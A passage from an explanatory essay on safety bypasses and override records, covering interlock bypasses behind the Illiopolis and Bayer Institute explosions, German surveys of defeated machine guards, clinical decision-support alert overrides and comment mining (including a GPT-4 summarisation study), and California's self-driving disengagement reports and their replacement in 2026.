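Both owners had received warnings. In 1992, a hazard review for Borden recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but neither change happened. In February 2004, another Illiopolis worker used the hose without permission and emptied the wrong reactor into a tank, which released vinyl chloride outdoors. Formosa retrained its operators and set a 1 April deadline for a new bypass design. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the fatal explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

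Formosa's three other US plants then adopted bypass permits. A manager must sign each one, staff must name substitute safeguards, and someone must review the bypass every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks such a policy, combined with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the explosion.

A later accident showed how a second approval can fail. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator had the key to one, and the control room operator had the key to the other. In May 2005, the control room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and opened both locks. About 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. The rule required a second person's key but did not require that person to check which reactor it would open.

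### The weak heater at Institute

Bayer CropScience made the pesticide methomyl at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. Leftover methomyl went into a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater, where heat broke it down so that the plant could burn the waste solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes, and if the vessel was too cool, methomyl could build up and later decompose all at once. Operators therefore had to put clean solvent in the vessel, circulate it and heat it to 135°C before adding any methomyl, which would then break down about as fast as it arrived.

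Interlocks kept the feed valve closed if the vessel was too cool, its pressure was too high, or the solvent was not circulating. But operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the required temperature. Heat from the methomyl then warmed it the rest of the way.

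In August 2008, the plant restarted the unit with a new control system and many unsolved faults. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock again, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. This time, nobody had filled the vessel with hot solvent first. At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding methomyl into the nearly empty vessel. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started. Because of problems elsewhere in the unit, the incoming liquid was up to 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%.

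When a worker started the circulation pump that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65°C, at least 70 degrees too cool. The methomyl was soon decomposing out of control, and the vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m. The accident killed two workers who had gone to find out why the pressure was rising. Officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

The operators' usual reason for the bypass seems to have been true, since several of them described the weak heater. But it could justify starting at only 5 or 10 degrees below the temperature limit, and the bypass removed the limit altogether. A permit could have set a lower temporary limit, if engineers agreed it was safe. Seeing the same request at startup after startup would also have given managers a reason to repair the heater.

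Operators did not have the password needed to bypass the temperature interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could turn off troublesome safety systems during a startup. If the software recorded who made each change, it would have recorded the supervisor's name for these changes instead of the operator's.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also criticised Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis, which assumed that the interlocks were always active and that operators followed the written procedure. The analysts noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system but recommended no remedy. After a fatal 1993 explosion in the same unit, under an earlier owner, investigators had recommended revising the rules on temporary bypasses, including those during startup.

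Claims Journal's *Bayer to Pay $143K Fine Over 2008 West Virginia Plant Explosion* (2010) reports that Bayer settled federal workplace safety citations over procedures, training and protective clothing. In 2015, Bayer agreed to a further settlement worth $5.6 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bayer CropScience to Enhance Safeguards at Chemical Facilities in Four States*. The penalty was $975,000, and most of the rest was for emergency preparedness and protecting the nearby river. Bayer never reopened the methomyl unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had also asked Bayer to consider deliberate bypassing in its hazard analyses, and the Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records the response as acceptable.

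### How often workers defeat machine guards

Accident reports cannot show how common hidden bypasses are, because investigators usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. Germany's accident insurers tried to find out in a study of metalworking companies, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The study is the source of the widely repeated figure that 37% of protective devices on machines are defeated.

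The figure is an estimate, not a count. According to the full report from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other company staff attending training courses. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were permanently or temporarily defeated. Companies' own safety specialists estimated the share at just under a third. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION nevertheless reports that the study "found" the 37% figure.

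Respondents to the questionnaire also gave reasons why people defeat guards. Time or productivity accounted for 43% of the reasons: saving time or working faster made up 22%, pressure to meet deadlines or targets 14%, and higher output 7%. Most of the answers came from experts explaining other people's behaviour rather than workers describing their own.

Inspectors completed a longer questionnaire on 202 machines where they found a defeated guard or an employee pointed one out. Where possible, they asked the operator what the bypass made easier. The results suggest that people may defeat guards while setting up a machine because they cannot otherwise see the work properly. DGUV also reports that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a guard. This sample cannot be used to estimate how often guards are defeated, because every machine in it had a defeated guard, and inspectors may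 have missed bypasses hidden in software.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards.

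The fall from 37% to 27.2% does not show that the problem has shrunk, because the earlier figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the later one is a share of machines in all sectors. In wood and metal companies, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating protective devices had become less common over ten years, but the researchers recruited partly through trade fairs and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

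Many of these bypasses were missing from the official record but not otherwise hidden. In the newer survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case, in their company or one they supervised, where a superior knew about a defeated safeguard. The estimated share of affected machines was 33% where superiors tolerated the practice and 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but awkward machines could also lead to both bypassing and tolerance. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard. Some machines came with a spare part for defeating the guard's switch.

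### What a bypass reveals about the design

European rules long concentrated on making guards hard to defeat. The standard EN 1088, which the 2006 study describes, required designers to prevent people from defeating an interlock by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, key or coin. ISO 14119, which replaced it in 2013, also requires designers to assess why someone would want to defeat the interlock.

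A packing machine, for example, may jam often. Its interlock stops the machine whenever a worker opens the guard, but the worker can find the cause of the jam only by watching the parts move. The designer lists the tasks people do on the machine, including cleaning, setting up and clearing jams. For each task, the designer asks whether a person can do it with the guard working, and whether defeating the guard would make the task faster, easier or more visible. DGUV offers a table for this assessment, "Incentive to bypass protective devices".

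Here the assessment would show a strong incentive to defeat the interlock. The designer could add a window, or a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open while the worker holds down a button. If an incentive remains, the designer makes the interlock harder to defeat, for example by hiding the switch or coding it so that an ordinary spare part will not operate it. If the designer only made the switch harder to defeat, the worker would still have no permitted way to see a jam.

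This approach treats bypassing as evidence about the machine as well as the worker. The newer German survey supports it, since respondents most often linked defeated safeguards with finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). The approach would also have suited the Bayer plant, where the weak heater gave operators a reason to bypass the interlock at every startup. It is less complete for Illiopolis, because an intercom would have made it easier to ask about the reactor, but a worker sure he was at the right one might not have asked.

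No design can remove every incentive to bypass a safeguard, because almost all safeguards take some time. A company that rewards output and ignores defeated guards can undo a good design.

### Finding bypasses that nobody recorded

A bypass log may contain no unauthorised entries because everyone follows the rules, or because those who break them also avoid the log. At Illiopolis, nothing recorded the use of the air hose. Another switch turned off the gas detectors during maintenance, and only its position showed that they were off. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks a formal risk calculation would probably not have counted the valve interlock as an independent safeguard, because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. Engineers cannot know *b* in the formula above if nobody records it, and they may wrongly assume it is close to zero.

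The simplest check is to compare the equipment with the log. If an inspector tests 50 interlocks and finds four bypassed, but the log lists only one, three are unrecorded. Inspections work best for permanent bypasses, because workers can undo a temporary one before the inspector arrives, especially if they know the date. According to the newer German estimates, temporary bypasses affect more machines than permanent ones.

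Automatic detection can cover the time between inspections. The control system can record the time and login for every bypass through its own screens. It can also check for combinations of readings that should be impossible, much as airlines search flight data for events that crews did not report. If a guard switch reads "closed" for a whole shift in which workers must have opened the guard to load material, someone has probably defeated the switch.

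The same method could have detected the air hose. The plant had signals for both the reactor's pressure and its valve position, and an open valve at 70 psi meant someone had bypassed the interlock or it had failed. An alarm at that moment would have come too late to stop the release, but it could have warned the operators upstairs to leave. Such alarms might also have exposed any earlier misuse that did not end in an accident.

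In the newer German survey, 72.4% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", including controls that detect when a safeguard is defeated, as a particularly effective measure, but the survey did not test whether they work. Bayer's new control system showed the status of its safety interlocks on a colour-coded display, and the operators started the unit anyway. A display helps only if someone has to act on it, so the software could, for example, restore the interlock when the permit expires, or keep the feed valve shut until a manager approves the bypass from a separate login.

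## What an override log can tell those who run the system

Even a log that contains every override does not show which alerts were wrong, because people override correct alerts too. An override is good evidence of a wrong alert only if people override wrong alerts much more often than correct ones.

### The likelihood ratio of an override

The *likelihood ratio* of an override measures this difference. It is the probability that people override an alert when it is wrong, divided by the probability that they override it when it is right:

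*LR* = P(override | alert wrong) / P(override | alert right).

The vertical bar means "given that". An alert counts as wrong here if it is irrelevant to the patient. An alert about a real risk counts as right, even if the doctor has good grounds for overriding it. A ratio of 1 means people override wrong and right alerts equally often, so an override is no evidence of a fault. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence.

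Suppose a hospital's software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are wrong. Two groups of doctors each see a set like this, and both override 95% of the wrong alerts. The inattentive doctors also override 80% of the right ones, because alert fatigue leads them to dismiss almost everything, while the attentive doctors override only 20%.

| | Inattentive doctors | Attentive doctors |
|---|---:|---:|
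| Wrong alerts overridden | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Right alerts overridden | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Override rate | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.19 | 4.75 |
| Share of overridden alerts that were wrong | 91.4% | 97.7% |
| Share of accepted alerts that were right | 30.8% | 64.0% |

Before a doctor responds to an alert, the chance that it is wrong is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after an override. They rise to 42.75 to 1 (97.7%) for the attentive doctors but only to about 10.7 to 1 (91.4%) for the inattentive doctors, whose overrides therefore add almost no evidence that the alert was wrong. The two groups' override rates are similar, even though the inattentive doctors ignore four times as many correct warnings.

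In this example, doctors accept alerts less often than they override them, and an acceptance is better evidence of whether the alert was right. When an inattentive doctor accepts an alert, the chance that it is right rises from 10% to 31%. An organisation that studies only overrides therefore misses some of its best evidence.

Inattention also makes it harder for a manager to tell good alerts from bad ones. If an alert was always wrong, both groups would override it 95% of the time. If another alert was right a quarter of the time, the attentive doctors would override it clearly less often, about 76% of the time. The inattentive doctors would override it about 91% of the time, so a manager could easily mistake it for the useless one.

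### The ratio in a Seoul emergency department

Managers cannot calculate the likelihood ratio from a log alone, because the log does not record which alerts were right. They also need reviewers to judge the alerts and the doctors' responses, as reviewers did for 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. Doctors there overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96.0%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (53.6%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. An override therefore raised the chance that an alert was irrelevant from 92.7% to 95.8%.

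This is a rough estimate. With only 28 relevant alerts, chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7. The reviewers, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse, also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant (kappa 0.47) and less about whether the responses were appropriate (0.28). The calculation counts the six responses they could not judge as acceptances, as the study's override rate does, but counting them as overrides would barely change the result.

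The ratio falls to almost exactly 1 if overrides are defined by the hospital's log. The researchers had picked 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. Each group contained 14 relevant alerts (7.0% and 7.7%, respectively), so an analyst could learn practically nothing from the logged response about whether an alert was relevant.

The log performed so badly because it missed most of the overrides in the second group. The alerts appeared as text on the ordering screen and did not require a response. If a doctor removed the order, the log recorded the alert as accepted. But many doctors then prescribed the same drug again, and the reviewers counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours. They found 355 overrides in all. The log had classed only 200 alerts as overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 recorded acceptances were really overrides.

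Some responses are neither an acceptance nor an override. The blood pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* had a "Remind me next visit" button, which users chose for 182 of 1,243 firings. A doctor may click it because the advice is sound but the visit is too short, or because it is the quickest way to close the window. The alert would look worse if these clicks were counted as overrides than if they were left out.

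A hospital could estimate its own ratio by reviewing a random sample of overridden alerts and another of accepted ones. Reviewing only overrides, as many of the appropriateness studies did, is not enough, because even among the inattentive doctors, 91% of the overridden alerts were wrong.

The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers check 200 overrides and 100 acceptances by the attentive doctors, they should find about five right alerts among the overrides and 64 among the acceptances. Scaled up to the full log of 875 overrides and 125 acceptances, these figures give a ratio of 4.4, close to the true 4.75. But if the reviewers happened to find eight right alerts among the overrides instead of five, the estimate would drop to 3.1.

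### What the log leaves out

An override log has no entry for a patient whose alert never appeared. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert that recommended thyroid tests for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. Someone changed the drug's internal code in the hospital's medication dictionary, but nobody updated the alert, so it stopped appearing for patients who had recently started the drug. Patients recorded under the old code could still trigger it, so ordinary entries would have kept appearing in the log.

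In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine faults in decision support software involving the way a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or as eye drops. Users could complain about the faults that triggered alerts wrongly, but other faults blocked alerts that should have appeared, and a doctor has little reason to notice a missing alert. A sudden drop in how often an alert fires can reveal that it has broken, but an alert that never worked shows no such drop.

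The log also doesn't show what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. Suppose all 1,000 alerts in the earlier example concern warfarin and the antibiotic, and an alert is right if the patient would bleed after taking both. The attentive doctors give both drugs to 875 patients, of whom 20 (2.3%) bleed. The inattentive doctors give them to 935 patients, of whom 80 (8.6%) bleed.

The alert prevented up to 80 bleeds among the attentive doctors' patients and at most 20 among the other doctors' patients. A manager who judged it by the harm that followed overrides would still think the attentive doctors hardly needed it. Nobody can see the prevented bleeds, because those patients did not take the drugs together. The manager also cannot see which 45 patients in each group went without a suitable antibiotic because of a false alarm.

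More data of the same kind would not solve this problem, because doctors chose which patients received both drugs. A hospital could learn more by randomly hiding the alert from some doctors and comparing all their patients with those of doctors who saw it, including patients whose doctors cancelled the order. Hiding an alert about a life-threatening combination would be hard to defend, but hiding one that doctors almost always override would be easier to justify.

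Pooled figures can also hide differences between users. If the attentive and inattentive doctors each handled half of a hospital's alerts, the combined likelihood ratio would be 1.9, which describes neither group. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020), an earlier study of the Seoul department, trainee doctors received 90% of the 102,887 alerts, so the overall override rate mostly reflects theirs. They overrode 64% of their alerts, compared with 56% for faculty. The gap remained after adjusting for differences in patients and alerts. But these figures come from the log, so part of the gap could reflect differences in how often each group removed an order and then re-entered it.

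Override rates may differ between specialties because the patients differ, as well as the doctors. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 warnings, but the rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The high rate in rheumatology may not mean that rheumatologists are ignoring genetics.

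The same data also suggest a different explanation. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings about patients with a previous prescription for this kind of painkiller, but only 4% of the other 949 (37). Rheumatologists treat painful joint diseases, so they probably see many patients who have already taken such drugs. They may be relying on the patient's experience of the drug, which the genetic rule does not consider. This may not be safe, because some harm from these painkillers takes a long time to appear.

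Because of such differences, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises managers against relying on a single override rate. It recommends that they also track how many alerts each group of staff receives, how quickly they respond, why they override, and what happens to patients.

### Using override counts to decide where to look

Override counts can help managers choose which alerts to investigate. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupted users in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the 11 had a stable pattern over the six months and an average override rate of 95%, compared with about 75% for the rest of the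 1,500.

A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed why people overrode these eight alerts. The panel blamed poor design for the overrides of three alerts and bad timing for those of a fourth, which a physician could set off by opening the allergy list before a nurse or pharmacist had finished with it. The other four existed to meet regulatory requirements, so the hospital could not simply switch them off. One of these reminded users about incomplete blood transfusion records, and they overrode it 96% of the time because they could not complete the records at that point.

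Overrides of the remaining three alerts had risen sharply. One warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one location. Technical staff found no errors in the rule or recent changes to it. Interviews with clinical staff and managers suggested that overrides rose because the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 around that time, and the alert had not changed to match. The managers' dashboards had shown when and where the overrides rose, but not why.

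### Angry comments in Boston

Free-text comments can supply some of the missing explanation. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher reading overrides noticed that some comments expressed strong frustration with the alerts, and these complaints identified real faults. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested in *Cranky comments* whether the hospital group could find faults this way systematically.

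The study used comments from May 2015 to March 2017 and excluded drug interaction warnings and similar medication checks. Of the 282 rules that had produced an alert in that period, 120 had at least ten comments, for a total of 36,369. One researcher took up to 50 random comments for each rule, 4,868 in all, and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it should not have. If the logic worked but did not account for an important fact in the patient's record, she classed it as a rule that could be improved. A second researcher checked her conclusions.

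Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken and 13 could be improved. These 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of all the rules in use. A single misfire was enough to count a rule as faulty, so these rules were not necessarily wrong most of the time.

One broken rule was for patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when the patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or nobody had measured it for 90 days. But it also appeared when a laboratory could not use a blood sample and entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the red blood cells had burst) instead of a number. One user commented, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). After staff corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

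Few hospitals can check thousands of comments against patients' records, so Aaron and colleagues compared three quick ways of ranking rules for investigation. The simplest was the number of comments per alert. The second was the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation listed as signs of annoyance. For the third, a researcher read ten comments for each rule and marked those worth investigating. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program, then learned which words and word pairs distinguished the marked comments and classified the rest.

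The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for these rankings, which is the share of faulty rules that reached the top 20 divided by the share of sound rules that did.

| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Likelihood ratio for a place in the top 20 |
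|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Signs of annoyance | 0.723 | 16 | 2.4 |
| Trained classifier | 0.738 | 17 | 3.4 |

A random selection of 20 rules would contain about 12 faulty ones, so the rules with the most comments per alert were less likely than average to be faulty. Users may comment on a rule because it is wrong, but they also use the comment field for notes about the patient. Annoyance was a better guide because it usually came from users who had read the alert, knew that it was wrong, and cared enough to object. A doctor who dismisses every alert by habit rarely types "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" under a recommendation to prescribe a beta blocker such as carvedilol.

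These results probably overstate how well the comment-based methods work. The researchers found the faults by reading comments, so they could have counted a broken rule as sound if its users never complained. They also left out the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which may have been faulty. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and so predict faults only indirectly.

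A valid complaint can also concern a small problem. Users correctly objected that an alert about blood tests for cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, appeared for patients who used only cyclosporine eye drops. Staff changed the rule, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly.

The method also depends on users feeling free to be rude. One comment in the study was "you are stupid". Doctors who expect colleagues or patients to read their comments will probably write more politely, so an accountable justification might improve a prescription but remove the wording that helps technical staff find a broken rule.

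Comments can reveal faults that a rule has had since it was created, which a check for sudden changes in alert numbers would miss. After the study, Partners began sending its technical team a daily email of all new comments, with the angry ones highlighted. It dropped the trained classifier because the comments averaged only 25 characters, so staff could read them all.

### A separate channel for complaints

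Users can also send complaints through a dedicated feedback form. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) compares such a form with override comments at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Besides the override comment field, each alert had a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking a face opened a window where the user could type feedback, and the software immediately emailed any text to the technical team, along with the user's name and a reference to the patient's visit.

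Users left 623,270 override comments but only 2,639 feedback comments, a ratio of about 236 to 1. The article gives the study period as 30 months, although its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, cover 41.

Rubins and colleagues judged that the smaller channel contained a higher proportion of useful complaints. They attribute this to the label, since people who click a link marked as feedback expect to reach those who maintain the alert. People using the override field often write about the patient instead. Some typed "please discuss with patient" when ordering an MRI, although the software did not send the comment to the scanning staff.

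The researchers classified 100 comments from each channel but published only the combined results, so the article doesn't show how much cleaner the feedback was. In the combined sample, 19% of comments reported that an alert had fired inappropriately and 14% that it had reached the wrong person, while 22% explained a clinical exception. At Mass General Brigham, feedback comments also came from fewer users (1,128) than override comments did (35,832), and more than half of the alerts received no feedback comments.

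Complaints may reveal a faulty alert sooner than override comments do. At one hospital group, staff temporarily changed an alert about an antidepressant that can interact with anaesthetics so that it would appear for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot for a guide. Someone then accidentally put this version into use. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient visits, compared with the usual 1.5 a day. A report through the ordinary help desk reached the team later, and the override comments would not have arrived until the next day.

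The larger channel still revealed faults. An alert warned anaesthetists that a patient had not received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, before bypass surgery. One user commented that the patient had already received one. The drug, carvedilol, was missing from the alert's list. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%. Aaron and colleagues had found a similar omission in another alert years earlier, so a hospital could also respond to one complaint by checking every rule that refers to the same group of drugs.

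Ratings without comments were of little use because the team could not tell what had annoyed the user. *Innovating to Improve Hospitalist Feedback on Clinical Decision Support Alerts* (2025) reports the opposite gap at another organisation. A feedback tool on about 400 alerts there had collected 1,956 responses by March 2025, but 43% had no rating. The most common rating was 1 out of 5, which might mean that the alerts were bad, or just that satisfied users seldom open a feedback form.

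The team at Mass General Brigham spent about an hour each working day reading override comments, and another half-hour on patients' records when a complaint needed investigation. A smaller hospital might not be able to spare anyone for this.

### Reading comments with language models

In 2023, Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt tried to reduce this work with GPT-4, then a leading language model. The hospital's users had written 85,886 comments in a year. The researchers selected eight alerts, which had 3,919 comments after blanks, single letters and likely passwords were removed. GPT-4 summarised the reasons for not accepting each alert, and two physicians independently did the same. Five specialists then rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

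GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the physicians. The other scores were almost equal, including 4.5 each for accuracy. The article's abstract also describes GPT-4's summaries as significantly more useful, but they scored 4.0 for usefulness and the physicians' scored 3.9. That difference narrowly missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The physicians' mistakes show why reading override comments suits software. Many comments on an alert about preventing blood clots gave the reason "ambulatory", meaning that the patient could walk. One physician left this reason out, and the other took the word to mean that the patient was in an outpatient clinic. People who read hundreds of short comments in a row easily miss a category. Liu and colleagues estimated that it would cost $8.17 for GPT-4 to process a year of comments on the 195 alerts that had at least 20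 comments each.

Even a complete summary of common override reasons may be a poor way to find faults. GPT-4 grouped some comments under "specific medical circumstances", which is accurate but too general to show what needs fixing. One physician, however, noted that an alert was checking the time of a blood test incorrectly. Such a comment may appear only once or twice among hundreds, and a summary of frequent themes can make it easy to miss. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts or safer care.

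Liu also led a study that used users' responses to alerts instead of their comments. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2024) reports that a program trained on two years of data predicted which alerts users would dismiss and generated 1,727 suggested changes from those predictions. One was based on the finding that users were less likely to accept a breast cancer screening reminder for a hospice patient. Staff later made changes that matched 76 of the suggestions, and clinicians judged that another 20 matched best practice. Together, these 96 changes would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts.

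The other 1,631 suggestions may have been right, but they needed review because the program predicted which alerts users would dismiss, regardless of whether they should. If inattentive doctors regularly ignored a valid warning for a certain group of patients, the program could suggest turning it off for those patients. Some suggestions pointed to problems with staffing, training or the order of work, which a change to the alert would not solve.

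No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether newer language models can turn override comments into better alerts. The closest work concerns other kinds of text. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with expert pharmacists on 96% of classifications of reported medication errors. Staff write these reports to describe what went wrong, so the reports usually contain far more detail than a 25-character comment. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), for a trial of a machine-learning alert about opioid overdoses, still calls for specialists in how people use technology to analyse override comments by hand.

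A newer model could investigate complaints as well as summarise them. Much of the work in the Boston study consisted of comparing each complaint with the patient's record and the logic of the rule. A model with access to all three could check whether the patient's potassium was 4.3, find the word that had set off the alert, and pass the case to someone who could correct the rule. It could also check accepted alerts, which would help a hospital estimate its likelihood ratio. Researchers would first have to compare the model's findings with those of clinicians, who often disagreed with one another in Seoul.

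## Override records in the oversight of AI systems

Hospitals keep override logs mainly to improve software that their own staff use. For many newer AI systems, the company that makes the system also writes the record, and regulators or customers may use it to judge the system. The company therefore has an interest in how many overrides are recorded, and often has some control over what counts as one. California regulators used this kind of record for more than a decade before dropping it.

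### Disengagements of self-driving cars

From 2014 to 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report each *disengagement* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The California regulation *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines this as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology has failed, or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. The count therefore combined overrides by drivers with cases in which the car detected a fault and handed over control.

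Companies reported autonomous vehicle disengagements to the California DMV once a year. The *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* form has one row per event, with space for the date, the type of road, who or what started the disengagement, and the facts that caused it. The rule required enough detail, in plain language, for a non-technical person to understand the circumstances. But the company submitted the form, often months after the driver had taken over.

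Many of the descriptions were boilerplate. Waymo, the self-driving car company, sorted its 63 disengagements for 2017 into six categories, according to The Robot Report, a robotics news site. The most common was "unwanted maneuver" (19 cases), followed by "perception discrepancy" (16). The label "unwanted maneuver" indicates that someone objected to what the car did but doesn't describe the maneuver.

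Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023, so companies used each one about 21 times on average. Each company generally followed its own templates. In one example, the driver judged that the car was too close to the edge of the road or lane, and the company gave the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which would fit almost any reason for a car to drift.

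Ward sorted the descriptions by their wording and attributed 1,926 disengagements, or 29%, to wrong predictions that led the car to plan a poor manoeuvre. A company that described many disengagements with the same phrase could therefore make its own problem look common across the industry.

The disengagement reports were also incomplete. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the reports for 2015 to 2019 with the companies' crash reports and found some disengagements only in the crash reports. The DMV did not require uniform terms for causes, so the researchers had to create their own categories.

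### Why the rates were not comparable

Newspapers and campaigners often divided a company's test miles by its disengagements to get a safety score. The California DMV advised against this, and its press release for the last full year of reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), states that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

One obstacle was that each company judged which events met the definition. In its report for 2016, Waymo explained that its cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many times a day, producing many thousands of disengagements a year, but the company considered the vast majority routine and unrelated to safety. Suppose a company has 5,000 disengagements in a year and reports 63. Classing another 1% of the 5,000 as safety-related would raise the reported number to 113.

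*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the data also do not include the types of road on which the cars drove. The form gave the type of road for each disengagement, but companies reported their miles only as totals, so nobody could calculate separate disengagement rates for motorways and city streets.

A company could lower its disengagement count by improving the car, but also by choosing easier roads, classing more takeovers as routine, or having its drivers wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Companies had a reason to want a low count, because outsiders used the figures despite the DMV's warning. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and said the data were not "exactly a vote of confidence" in a new venture by Uber and Lucid.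 Nuro's software may have become worse, but a company that moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more cautious could show the same fall.

The reports also lacked the outcome that would have mattered most: what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. They also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which let companies run a commercial service. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

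### What California requires now

New California rules took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on test cars began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports on deployed cars were due by 30 September.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. It also notes that the industry collectively opposed expanding the reports. This explanation does not match the old rule, which covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Waymo's 2016 report quotes the DMV as saying it had worded the definition to exclude routine disengagements. Companies may have reported routine events anyway, but the DMV could then have enforced its definition instead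 of dropping the reports.

Several narrower records have replaced the disengagement report.

| Record | What a company must report | Details required |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Time, place, a cause from set categories, and a plain-language description |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs retrieval or a human driver | Speed limit, minutes stopped, and whether it blocked emergency services |
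| Braking event | A test car in self-driving mode slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Place, the type of object that seemed to trigger the braking, and the speed lost |

The braking report works much like airlines' flight data monitoring, since events are identified by measurement and nobody has to admit to anything. The DMV also dropped a proposal to require companies seeking changes to a driverless testing permit to describe every factor behind each braking event, because collecting those explanations would take too much work.

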